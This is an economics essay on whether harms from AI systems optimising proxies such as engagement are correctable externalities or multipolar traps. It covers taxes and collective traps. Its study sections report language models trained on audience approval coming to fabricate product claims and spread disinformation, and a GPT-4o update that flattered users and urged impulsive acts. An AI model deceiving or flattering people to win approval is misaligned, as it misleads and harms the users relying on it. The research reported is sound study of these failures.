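# AI Proxy Harms: Correctable Externalities or a Trap That Also Binds Regulators?

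## Proxies, external costs and multipolar traps

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually want. Companies that run social-media feeds, chatbots and delivery services use proxies such as time spent, clicks, star ratings and cost per task, and artificial intelligence has made all of them easier to optimise. Some of what the proxy leaves out then gets worse. One view is that this is an ordinary market failure, which governments can correct with taxes, lawsuits or rules. The other is that it is a trap, because governments compete with one another and acting puts them at a disadvantage.

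In a stylised case, four companies each run a feed or a chatbot. Each uses a model to predict how much longer the user will stay after seeing every possible next item or reply, and shows the one with the highest prediction. The company that tunes its model most aggressively takes user hours from the other three and sells more advertising or subscriptions, so the others tune theirs too. A few years later, the four have roughly the market shares they started with, but people across the population, including some who use none of the four products, concentrate a little less well, sleep a little worse or trust each other a little less. How far real feeds and chatbots do this kind of damage is an empirical question, but taking these facts as given makes the dispute over remedies easier to follow.

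### Why the measurable goal wins

Proxies are common, and most are useful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Each is related to what people care about but doesn't measure all of it.

Part I of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why measurable goals tend to win. Christiano compares getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To get Bob's vote, one can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search it for whatever leads to the vote. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide, because no quick signal separates a good answer from a bad one, so somebody has to understand the problem.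 Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life.

The gap between the two kinds of goal is old, but Christiano argues that machine learning widens it by letting people test a huge number of strategies for achieving the measurable one. The four companies illustrate this. Each learns within minutes, from millions of users, whether a change to the model lengthened sessions, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether users spent that time well. Evidence of that comes years later, if at all, and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in the user's life.

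Christiano expects that, for a time, people will spot the manipulation, improve the proxy and add restrictions. But as the systems grow more complex, repairing them becomes too hard for human reasoning alone and comes to depend on trial and error against some other measurable target. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals works against large-scale repairs. The forecast concerns a world with far more capable AI, and it describes what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. In the comments beneath the essay, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Today's feeds are at most a mild early instance of what he had in mind, so evidence about them is not a test of the whole forecast.

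The general name for a proxy coming apart from its goal is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone leans on them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as optimisation causing a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. Their simplest model fits on one line. Let M be session length, G what the session is worth to the user, and e everything else that keeps people looking at a screen:

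M = G + e

Choosing items with a high M brings a high G on average, but it also brings a high e, so the user gets less than M suggests. This shortfall is disappointing but need not harm anyone. Harm requires what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal case, in which strong selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. A two-hour session may well mean that somebody found a good film, but a six-hour session ending at four in the morning probably doesn't, and a model that searches for the longest sessions will find many like it.

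In the definition above, the goal belongs to whoever is optimising. But a company may want only revenue, and session length may track revenue very well. The company has then made no mistake, and better metrics would not change its conduct. The failure is in society's proxy, profit, which a market economy relies on as a rough measure of the value that firms deliver to consumers. Christiano includes profit among the proxies he expects to diverge from what they are meant to measure. "Proxy harm" will therefore mean harm that arises because someone optimises a proxy where it no longer tracks what people want. In a case like this one, the remedy has to change what is profitable.

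### The harm as an external cost

Economists have had a theory of such cures for about a century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished an activity's private net product, what it yields to the people who run it, from its social net product, what it yields to everybody. Industrialists generally care only about the private one, and self-interest puts resources to good use only where the two are equal at the margin. Where they diverge, Pigou concluded, certain specific acts of government interference could be expected to raise national income.

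The divergence that matters here is now called an externality, or external cost, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the parties to a transaction and is not in its price. In Pigou's description, A performs a service for B, who pays for it, and in doing so A also harms other people, who have no way to make A compensate them. AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, reproduces this description from the economist Ronald Coase's critique of Pigou. If an extra hour on a feed is worth 10 cents to the company and its user together but costs other people 15 cents, the hour happens anyway, and everyone taken together is 5 cents worse off. A corrective tax of 15 cents would stop it.

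An external cost in Pigou's sense falls on someone outside the transaction. If a user loses sleep over a chatbot, her lost sleep is not an external cost, because she is a party to the transaction, but the accident she causes on the way to work the next morning is. Governments do protect buyers from products that harm them, but they need a different justification, usually that the buyer did not know about the harm or could not help it.

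Pigou's theory doesn't assume a perfect state either, and he treated the state's fitness to correct externalities as an open question. AIER, which is generally skeptical of government intervention, says he may have been too optimistic about improving what governments do, but that he had no illusions about how hard it is for them to act correctly.

### The harm as a trap

The other description, the multipolar trap, comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Many parties compete for some X, and an opportunity arises to get more X by sacrificing some other value. Those who take it prosper, while those who refuse fall behind or disappear. In the end, the parties have about the same relative positions as before, but the value is gone. All of them may dislike the result, but none can escape it by acting alone. The four companies with their unchanged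 market shares fit this description closely.

In Alexander's clearest example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if all of them run filters, each makes $700. If one farmer, Steve, switches his off, he makes $999 and the others make $699, so others start to copy him. Once four hundred farms have stopped filtering, Steve makes $600, less than the $700 he made when everybody filtered, and the farmers still running filters make $300. A voluntary pact fails because each farmer does best by staying out while everybody else signs.

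Alexander leaves out the algebra, which shows how strong the incentive to pollute is. If *k* other farms are polluting, a farmer earns 700 − *k* dollars with the filter on and 999 − *k* with it off, so he gains $299 by switching it off whatever *k* is. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. Goodwill, foresight and a clear understanding of the problem do not remove the incentive.

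Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, traces Alexander's pessimism to an apparent assumption that people are 100% selfish, and suggests that niceness might win if they were 95% selfish. In the lake example it would not, at least if the remaining 5% is the weight a farmer gives to his neighbours' losses. Polluting saves him $299 and costs them $999 in total, which he would count as only about $50. He would have to weigh their losses at roughly 30% to stop polluting. If the filter cost $40, 5% would be enough. The weight needed to escape a trap therefore depends on how much money cooperating costs. For session length, that cost is the revenue a company gives up by shortening sessions.

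Alexander grants that much competition is benign because firms win customers partly by giving them what they value. A coffee plantation cannot let its coffee get too bad, because people would stop buying it. This protects customers only as long as what sells is also what satisfies them. If a pesticide raises the yield but makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, the plantations that use it will outcompete the others. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which a whole industry optimizes for sales as a proxy for customer satisfaction.

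### Who stands outside the lake

The fish farms are both a trap and a textbook externality. One farmer's waste costs the other 999 farmers $999 a month, and none of that appears in his accounts. Charging him $999 a month for running without a filter, or any amount above $299, would make the filter his better choice whatever the others do. This change in payoffs would remove the trap. Similarly, the four companies' race for session length can be a trap for them and, to the extent that the harm falls on outsiders, an external cost that a government can price.

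People disagree about whether anyone is in a position to impose the charge. Alexander says government can easily solve the pollution problem for a lake inside one country, because it combines agreements with a means of enforcing them. Governments don't take part in the competition between fish farms, but they do compete with each other for businesses. Alexander's list of traps includes jurisdictions that lure businesses with lower taxes and fewer regulations until all of them have cut both.

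In the lake example, whether the trap also binds governments depends on how much of the benefit from filters stays at home. If ten countries share the lake, with a hundred farms each, a government that orders filters makes its farms pay $30,000 a month. Every farm on the lake gains $100, so its own farms gain only $10,000 and the other $90,000 goes abroad. No government will act alone, although each country would be $70,000 better off if all ten did. If two countries share the lake instead, with five hundred farms each and the same waste and filters, ordering filters costs a country's farms $150,000 and brings them $250,000. Either government would then order filters whatever the other did.

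Feeds and chatbots look more like the second version in this respect. The people whose attention or trust suffers mostly live in the same country as the users, so a government that protects them keeps most of the benefit. The argument that governments are trapped therefore has to be that strict rules would lose them firms, revenue or strategic standing to rivals with laxer rules. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) includes a fictional version of this, in which lax countries boom and strict ones loosen their rules or fall behind.

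Requiring an actor that faces no competitive pressure would be too strict. Alexander's only existing candidate is an absolute monarch, and even a monarch has to keep his generals loyal. A government can impose the charge if it gains more than it loses by doing so, which may be true for some kinds of harm but not others.

### The two positions

On one view, proxy harms are correctable because they are costs that prices leave out. A tax, damages or a rule that binds every competitor at once would add those costs to prices. Competition, which caused the harm, would then help reduce it, because firms would gain by finding cheap ways to do less harm. Firms would not need good intentions, and none would lose ground to competitors by complying. A government could do this for its own users without waiting for other governments, because firms want access to those users.

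Those who see a trap can accept the economics and still expect governments not to act on it. A government that moves first risks losing investment, tax revenue, military advantage and the votes of people who enjoy the products, so it may not levy the right tax even if it knows exactly what that tax is. The longer it waits, the more its voters and officials depend on the systems it would have to restrain.

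Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented beneath *What failure looks like*, thought the middle ground between these outcomes unstable. With fairly well-aligned AI, he expected, people would largely reverse things like click-maximisation on Facebook; if they had already lost the power to reverse them, matters would run on to a near-total loss of control. One can doubt that the outcomes are so extreme and still agree that the power to reverse a harm deserves a question of its own. Anyone judging a particular proxy harm has five questions to answer, and the order matters, since an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

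1. Who bears the harm, and does competition cause it? If a monopolist would tune its feed in the same way, there is no trap between firms to escape.
2. Which remedy fits? A tax needs an estimate of the harm, a lawsuit needs somebody who can trace the harm to a firm, and a rule needs conduct that an inspector can recognise.
3. Can one government apply the remedy alone, at a cost it will accept? If it can, rivalry between governments is no obstacle for this harm.
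4. If it cannot, can governments agree to act together, and would they notice if one of them cheated?
5. Will they keep the power to act for as long as the remedy has to last?

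## Finding who is harmed and whether competition is the cause

A feed or chatbot designed for long sessions can harm several groups, and a remedy that protects one group may do nothing for another. Choosing a remedy therefore starts with identifying who is harmed and whether competition between the companies causes the harm.

### Four kinds of harm

Some of the harm falls on third parties, such as people hurt when a chatbot user who hasn't slept causes an accident on her way to work. This is an external cost in Pigou's sense, and the usual remedy is to make the company pay for it.

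Users may also misjudge their own interest. Someone might open a feed most nights intending to stay five minutes, stay for two hours and regret it. This may harm nobody else, so the case for intervening depends on showing that her choices are a poor guide to what is good for her, which is harder than showing that factory smoke reaches the neighbours. Warnings, different default settings and limits on particular design features address the mistake directly. A tax could also reduce it, but people who are not making the mistake would pay it too.

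Users can also harm one another just by joining. A student who would rather do without Instagram may open an account because her classmates make their evening plans there, and once she joins, those who still haven't miss out on a little more. Warning her about the product would not help, because she has not made a mistake. Quitting alone would leave her worse off, so she needs a limit that also covers her classmates.

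Finally, a company can hurt its own owners. Suppose a retailer replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot and pays the manager a bonus for a low cost per call. The chatbot gets callers off the line quickly, and many of them start shopping elsewhere. This is a management failure. The callers suffer too, but they can switch retailers, and the owners lose money until they fix the problem, so a government can usually leave it to the owners.

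One product can do all of these things at once, and people often cite evidence of one as if it were evidence of another. For example, users' regret about their screen time does not show that it harms anyone else.

### The single-seller test

We can test whether competition is the cause by asking whether a company with no rivals would do the same thing. Suppose each of the four companies can spend $3 million a year to tune its feed more aggressively, and that this brings in $10 million of extra advertising. Of that, $8 million comes from hours users would have spent on the other three feeds, and $2 million from hours they would have been asleep. Each company then gains $7 million by tuning. But when all four do it, the $8 million each takes from the others cancels out, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if none had. A single owner of all four feeds would foresee this and not tune them.

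If the proportions are the other way round, with $8 million coming out of sleep, the single owner makes $5 million on each feed and tunes them all, so competition is not the cause. The harm to users or outsiders may be just as bad or worse, and a tax or a rule may still be the right response. But companies that are all making money from the harm will oppose the rule, even though it would put none of them at a disadvantage to the others, whereas companies losing money in a race have a reason to welcome a rule that stops it.

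Competition can also reduce harm. A single seller can't lose irritated users to a gentler feed, so it may tune its own feed harder than four rivals would. In other markets competition makes things worse, as in the AI Layoff Trap, a model in which each firm's layoffs shrink its competitors' sales as well as its own.

Researchers can rarely observe the same product with and without rivals, which makes it hard to tell whether competition causes the harm. Much of the evidence people cite about competition is really about optimisation.

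### Training a model to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, reported that competition for an audience makes language models less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated settings. Depending on the setting, the model wrote two sales pitches for a product listed on Amazon, two campaign statements for a candidate, or two social-media posts about a news article. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty customers, voters or users with different personalities, who each commented on the two messages and picked one.

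El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version that the majority had picked. In a variant that they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. To measure the gain, they put the trained model up against its untrained self on new products, candidates and articles, so that 50% of the votes would mean no improvement. They had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of bad behaviour, and a hand-check of 100 messages mostly agreed with its verdicts. With text feedback, they found the following:

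| Setting | Model | Wins against untrained self | Share of messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
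| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the instructions told the models to be truthful. In one example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material, while the trained one called it silicone, which the product description did not support. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose the most, nearly tripling. But Llama's fell by more than a quarter, and some of the other changes involve very few messages. For example, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to thirteen.

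The headline figures in El and Zou's abstract also need some care, because those for sales and elections combine results from different trained models. The abstract puts a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3% comes from the version of Llama trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9% with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The social-media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

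El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies. The trained models won by at least about as much as before. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Which kinds of dishonesty help a model win therefore seems to depend on the audience.

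Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the result with simulated customers. But they only read descriptions. A customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated claims.

The bigger problem for the single-seller test is that the training included no rival seller. Both pitches came from the same model, and the audience had to pick one of them. A monopolist could use the same procedure to choose between two drafts of its own advertisement. The results are decent evidence that training a model on approval can make it dishonest without anybody intending it. To show that competition is the cause, one would have to train another model as the only seller, with customers who either buy from it or walk away, and see whether it turned out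 more honest.

### What an engagement-ranked feed selects

Twitter, now X, lets users choose between tweets ranked by predicted engagement and the latest tweets from accounts they follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this real feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from followed accounts. The users then rated all of these in random order. Because the second list already reflects whom people chose to follow, the difference between the lists comes from the ranking.

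The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, since Twitter wants them to come back, but it left them both happier and angrier.

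The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. For political tweets, users did not prefer the algorithm's selection to the latest tweets. Yet earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So, at least for politics, time spent did not match what people said they wanted. When the researchers re-ranked the collected tweets by users' stated preferences, the result was less angry and hostile, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views.

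It is less clear who bears the harm. Users bear it themselves if they only get a feed they value less than another they could have had, but if they go on to treat their political opponents worse, they also harm others, including people who have never used Twitter. The ratings measure feelings immediately after reading, so they cannot distinguish brief hostility from lasting hostility. The participants were also people who do paid online surveys and were willing to install the researchers' browser extension, and they rated one platform at one moment.

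The audit also cannot show whether competition is to blame. Twitter sells advertising, so it gains from an extra minute of use whether users take that minute from TikTok or from sleep. In the example with four companies, the answer depended on the split between those two sources, and measuring it would require data on what users gave up.

### Users who trap one another

People who dislike a platform can stop using it, so economists normally infer that those who stay are better off with it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tests this inference for TikTok and Instagram among American college students. The test depends on asking students about the same platform in different circumstances.

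In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues first asked student users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everybody else stayed on. A computer then drew an offer at random, and a student could receive it only if it was at least as high as the amount she had asked for. A student who asked for too much could miss a deal she wanted, so she had reason to answer honestly. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. By the usual reasoning, four weeks on each platform is worth about that much to them.

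The researchers then asked the same question but told students that all other participants at their university would get an offer too. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as expected for a product that is more useful when friends are on it. Last, they asked students to choose whether all participants, themselves included, would deactivate their accounts for four weeks or nobody would. The average user would pay $24 for the TikTok shutdown and $6 for the Instagram one. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform around. Among students without an account, 83% would pay to have TikTok switched off and 56% would pay to have Instagram switched off.

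A little algebra reconciles these answers. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's well-being with an account when a share *X* of the others have one, let *u*(0, *X*) be her well-being without an account, and set *u*(0, 0), a world in which nobody has one, to zero. For the average TikTok user,

*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = $55

*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *u*(0, *X*) = −$79. Taken literally, being the one left out makes her $79 worse off over four weeks, and having an account recovers $55 of that. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use a product they wish did not exist. When they asked users who felt this way why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

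Students in this trap resemble Alexander's fish farmers. The average user wanted $39 to leave TikTok even when the researchers were making offers to everyone else, so she would rather keep her account whether or not other students keep theirs. Yet she would also pay for everyone, including herself, to lose access. A voluntary pact to quit would have the same problem as a voluntary pact to run filters, because each member would prefer to break it.

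But the competition here is between users. A 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* points out that such a trap can arise with a single platform. A monopolist would also have the same reason as any other seller to make not using its product worse. For instance, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X blocks them from seeing full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would help by itself. By the single-seller test, then, rivalry between companies is not what keeps these students on TikTok.

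One might suspect that students just enjoy disapproving of technology companies. To check, the researchers asked about map and navigation apps as well, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them. Other doubts are harder to answer:

- The participants were college students, who may fear missing out more than older adults do. According to the 2023 draft, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 42% said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still there.
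- The answers are predictions. The researchers had promised a campus-wide shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and nobody in the experiment had lived through one.
- Students' answers varied with the question. Although 60% of TikTok users preferred four weeks without it on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it.
- Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

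The central finding is still plausible, since the difference between the two prices is large. But the students priced the whole platform, not the way it ranks posts. An Instagram that showed photographs in the order people posted them might leave the holdouts just as lonely. The experiment is good evidence that students harm one another by joining, but it does not measure how much of that harm comes from optimising a proxy.

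### When firms drop a bad proxy themselves

Companies sometimes remove a harmful proxy without government pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together these adjustments had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

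The warning signs before the launch were hard to measure. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive evaluation and trial results. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch if testers had concerns, even when the metrics looked good.

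This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check the trial results. It doesn't mention competitors, so we can't tell whether they influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI withdrew a version that had gone too far, but it kept user feedback as a signal. Milder flattery, which people like and nobody complains about, could get through the same process. Still, this was a clear case of a bad proxy that lasted only a few days.

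In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the forum writer Grue_Slinky expected this to be the normal course of events and gave the example of George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. According to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s, so he tried to compute a diet of under 1,500 calories that would leave him feeling full. He told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. That diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

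Grue_Slinky argued that people generally try new tools on everything, notice where the results are bad and stop using them there, usually before doing much damage. Computers, for example, have not made anyone forget about love or justice, even though neither can be computed. Grue_Slinky made two further objections to Christiano, but did not claim that any of the three was decisive. The first was that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s, with no particular sign of the failure Christiano described. The second was that it was unclear why one should worry about the gap between what is easy and hard to measure rather than, say, the gap between problems with a lot of data and problems with little.

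On the last point, the two gaps largely coincide for the companies discussed here, because clicks and minutes are easy to measure and extremely plentiful. The lack of evidence is a weaker objection now than it was then. The Twitter audit found the kind of divergence that Christiano's argument predicts, though it was mild, and the GPT-4o episode was another example.

The comparison with Dantzig is more instructive because he had several advantages. He chose the goal, read the menu before anyone cooked it, and would have had to drink the vinegar himself. A ranking algorithm sends its selections straight to users, and they, not the people who choose its goal, lie awake as a result. OpenAI's case was in between. Its model reached users before anybody had noticed the problem, but a single conversation was enough to reveal it, and the model annoyed the same people whose approval the company had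 been measuring.

Without those advantages, self-correction is much less likely. If the harm is slow, there is no single incident to investigate. A company may change its model dozens of times while its users gradually sleep less, and by the time anyone notices, no particular update is to blame. Tracing the damage to one company is then a problem for courts as much as for engineers. If the harm is diffuse, the people who bear it may not appear in the company's data at all. Someone whose colleagues have become more hostile about politics can't report that with a thumbs-down button, and neither can a student who feels left out because she is not on Instagram.

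Profitable harm can persist even when everyone can see it. A retailer that loses customers because of its chatbot has a strong reason to replace it, and OpenAI gained little by keeping a model that irritated people. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, kept people on the site longer while selecting political tweets they did not prefer. A company can know this and still have no financial reason to change, whether or not it has rivals, unless the harm costs it more than it earns from the extra time people spend on the site.

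## Setting a tax on the harm

A company that profits from a harmful activity needs a financial reason to stop. A corrective tax provides one by charging the company for the external cost of each additional unit of that activity.

To derive the right rate, suppose that a user spends *h* hours a month on a feed, and that one more hour would be worth 40 − *h* cents to her and the company together. They carry on until another hour is worth nothing to them, which happens at 40 hours. Suppose too that one more hour costs other people *h*/3 cents, so that heavy use does more damage per hour than light use. Counting everybody's interests, she should stop when the two amounts are equal:

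40 − *h* = *h*/3

This gives 30 hours. At that point another hour would cost other people 10 cents, so the corrective tax is 10 cents an hour. With the tax, another hour is worth 30 − *h* cents to the user and the company, so they stop at 30 hours. The ten hours they give up were worth 50 cents to them and cost other people about $1.17.

The government does not need to know which users or companies can cut back most easily. With a 10-cent tax, those who value an hour at less than 10 cents give it up, and the rest pay. But the government must know how the harm changes with use. An official who measured the harm today, at 40 hours of use, would find a cost of 13.3 cents, and a tax at that rate would cut use to less than 27 hours.

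### A race that a tax can stop

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that hurt one another by reducing consumer demand, and a tax that stops them. No firm in the model optimises a proxy, and the result depends on strong assumptions. The model is still useful here because one can calculate each step by which competition causes the harm and the tax prevents it.

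When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it saves money, but the worker then has less to spend, and some of that spending would have gone to the firm's competitors. Take five identical firms with 1,000 tasks each. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves *s* = $70. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the five firms together

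ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

in sales. Because they share the market equally, the firm that automates the task loses only a fifth of this, or $7. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI to the next task rises steadily from nothing to *k* = $100 for the last one. With *N* firms, each stops when that cost has used up the rest of the saving, at a share of its tasks equal to

(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* = (70 − 7)/100 = 63%

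If the five decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at

(*s* − ℓ)/*k* = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%

The table gives the change in one firm's profit, compared with a world in which nobody automates.

| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | $6,125 | −$1,715 |
| Firm automates 63% | $10,045 | $2,205 |

In both columns, the firm gains $3,920 by going to 63%. Like Alexander's fish farmers, the firms have a dominant strategy, and following it costs each of them nearly two-thirds of what it could have gained from AI. Competition causes this loss, since a monopolist would bear the whole $35 and stop at 35%, while two firms would go to 52.5%.

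Talking would not help, because a firm that has promised to stop at 35% still gains $3,920 by breaking its promise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the problem a true externality rather than a coordination failure. In a coordination failure, several outcomes are stable and people need only settle on one. For example, once drivers agree which side of the road to use, nobody gains by switching. Here only one outcome is stable. A pact that leaves out any firm also falls short. If four of the five firms maximised their joint profit, they would count $28 of the $35 and automate 42% of their tasks, while the fifth would stay at 63%.

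A binding contract among all five firms would work in principle, but a firm cannot easily see how much of a rival's work AI is doing, so it could not tell who had cheated. Retaliating later would not help much, because layoffs and investments in AI are hard to reverse. A tax authority could check more easily because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

The corrective tax charges each firm for the part of the damage that falls on the other four:

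ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) = 35 × 4/5 = $28 per automated task

A firm now stops at (70 − 28 − 7)/100 = 35%, which is the joint optimum. The rate doesn't have to be exact, because the firms' loss grows with the square of the gap between their actual level of automation and the level that would be best for them jointly. A tax of $14 would cut automation to 49% and remove three-quarters of the loss. A tax of $56 would cut it to 7%, which is as bad for the firms as no tax, but any tax between zero and $56 would leave them better off if the government returns the revenue to them.

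If the tax revenue doesn't go back to the firms, they are worse off than in the race. Each would pay $28 on each of 350 tasks, or $9,800, to escape a race that costs it $3,920. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, whose retraining would also restore some of the lost demand. That may be fairer, but it gives the firms a reason to oppose the tax, even though it would end a race that hurts them.

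Other popular remedies work less well in the model. A 30% tax on profits reduces every profit by the same proportion, so 63% remains the better choice. To change what a firm does, a tax has to make the next automated task less profitable. A universal basic income adds the same amount to every cell of the table, so it doesn't change the choice either. Retraining does narrow the gap. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their income instead of 30%, ℓ would fall to $20 and the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16.

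The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and in the basic version the firms' owners spend nothing on the sector's products. If owners do spend some of their profits on them, the gap narrows. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, the externality changes sign, so firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because in the past displaced workers have suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. But they say they have identified a vulnerability rather than diagnosed a crisis already under way.

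The firms do automate more than is good for them, but the loss to society as a whole may also be smaller than the paper suggests. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so lost demand lowers prices. This hurts the firms, but anyone who still has an income can buy the same goods for less. The paper leaves out that benefit because it measures welfare by adding up profits and wages in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar point about AI that raises output.

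### Finding something to tax

An official in the layoff model could estimate the $35 from statistics on wages, spending and unemployment, and could count the automated tasks. Proxy harms are harder to tax because they arise in whatever the proxy leaves out, which is usually what nobody measures well. For instance, nobody knows the cost, in cents per tweet, of the hostility that Milli and colleagues measured on Twitter. Bursztyn and colleagues obtained a dollar figure for TikTok, but it covers the whole platform rather than another minute of use or a more aggressive ranking.

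A government would therefore have to tax something it can measure, such as minutes of use, advertising revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that companies count to measure language model use). The taxed quantity then becomes a new proxy, this time for the harm, and companies will look for the cheapest way to reduce it.

Suppose that half the hours on a feed go to good films and half to late-night scrolling. The company earns 5 cents from an hour of film, which harms nobody, and 12 cents from an hour of scrolling, which costs other people 15 cents. The average harm is 7.5 cents an hour, so the government taxes every hour at that rate. The films now lose money, so the company drops them. Scrolling still earns 4.5 cents an hour, so it stays, and so does all of the harm. A tax of 15 cents an hour on scrolling alone would have worked, but officials would have to define scrolling, and the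 company could avoid the tax by making its feed look like something else.

A tax on tokens could go wrong in a similar way, because a chatbot's careful paragraph explaining why a user may be mistaken would incur more tax than six words of flattery.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, find the same kind of problem when they look for a way to tax data centres, which can raise neighbours' water and electricity bills. A tax on tokens would miss the computing used to train new models, and companies might switch to computing that uses no taxable tokens. A tax on purchases of computing time would cover training too, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Electricity is easier to tax because utilities already meter it, but it is hard to separate the electricity used for AI from that used for a data centre's other work. Virginia's legislature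 has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Faivre and Cen say that a corrective tax should fall on something that officials can verify, that closely tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. Electricity is a good thing to tax when using it causes the harm, but a poor choice for a feed that keeps people up at night, which may need no more power than a dull one. Session length is clearly something that officials can verify and the taxpayer can reduce, but not something that closely tracks the harm.

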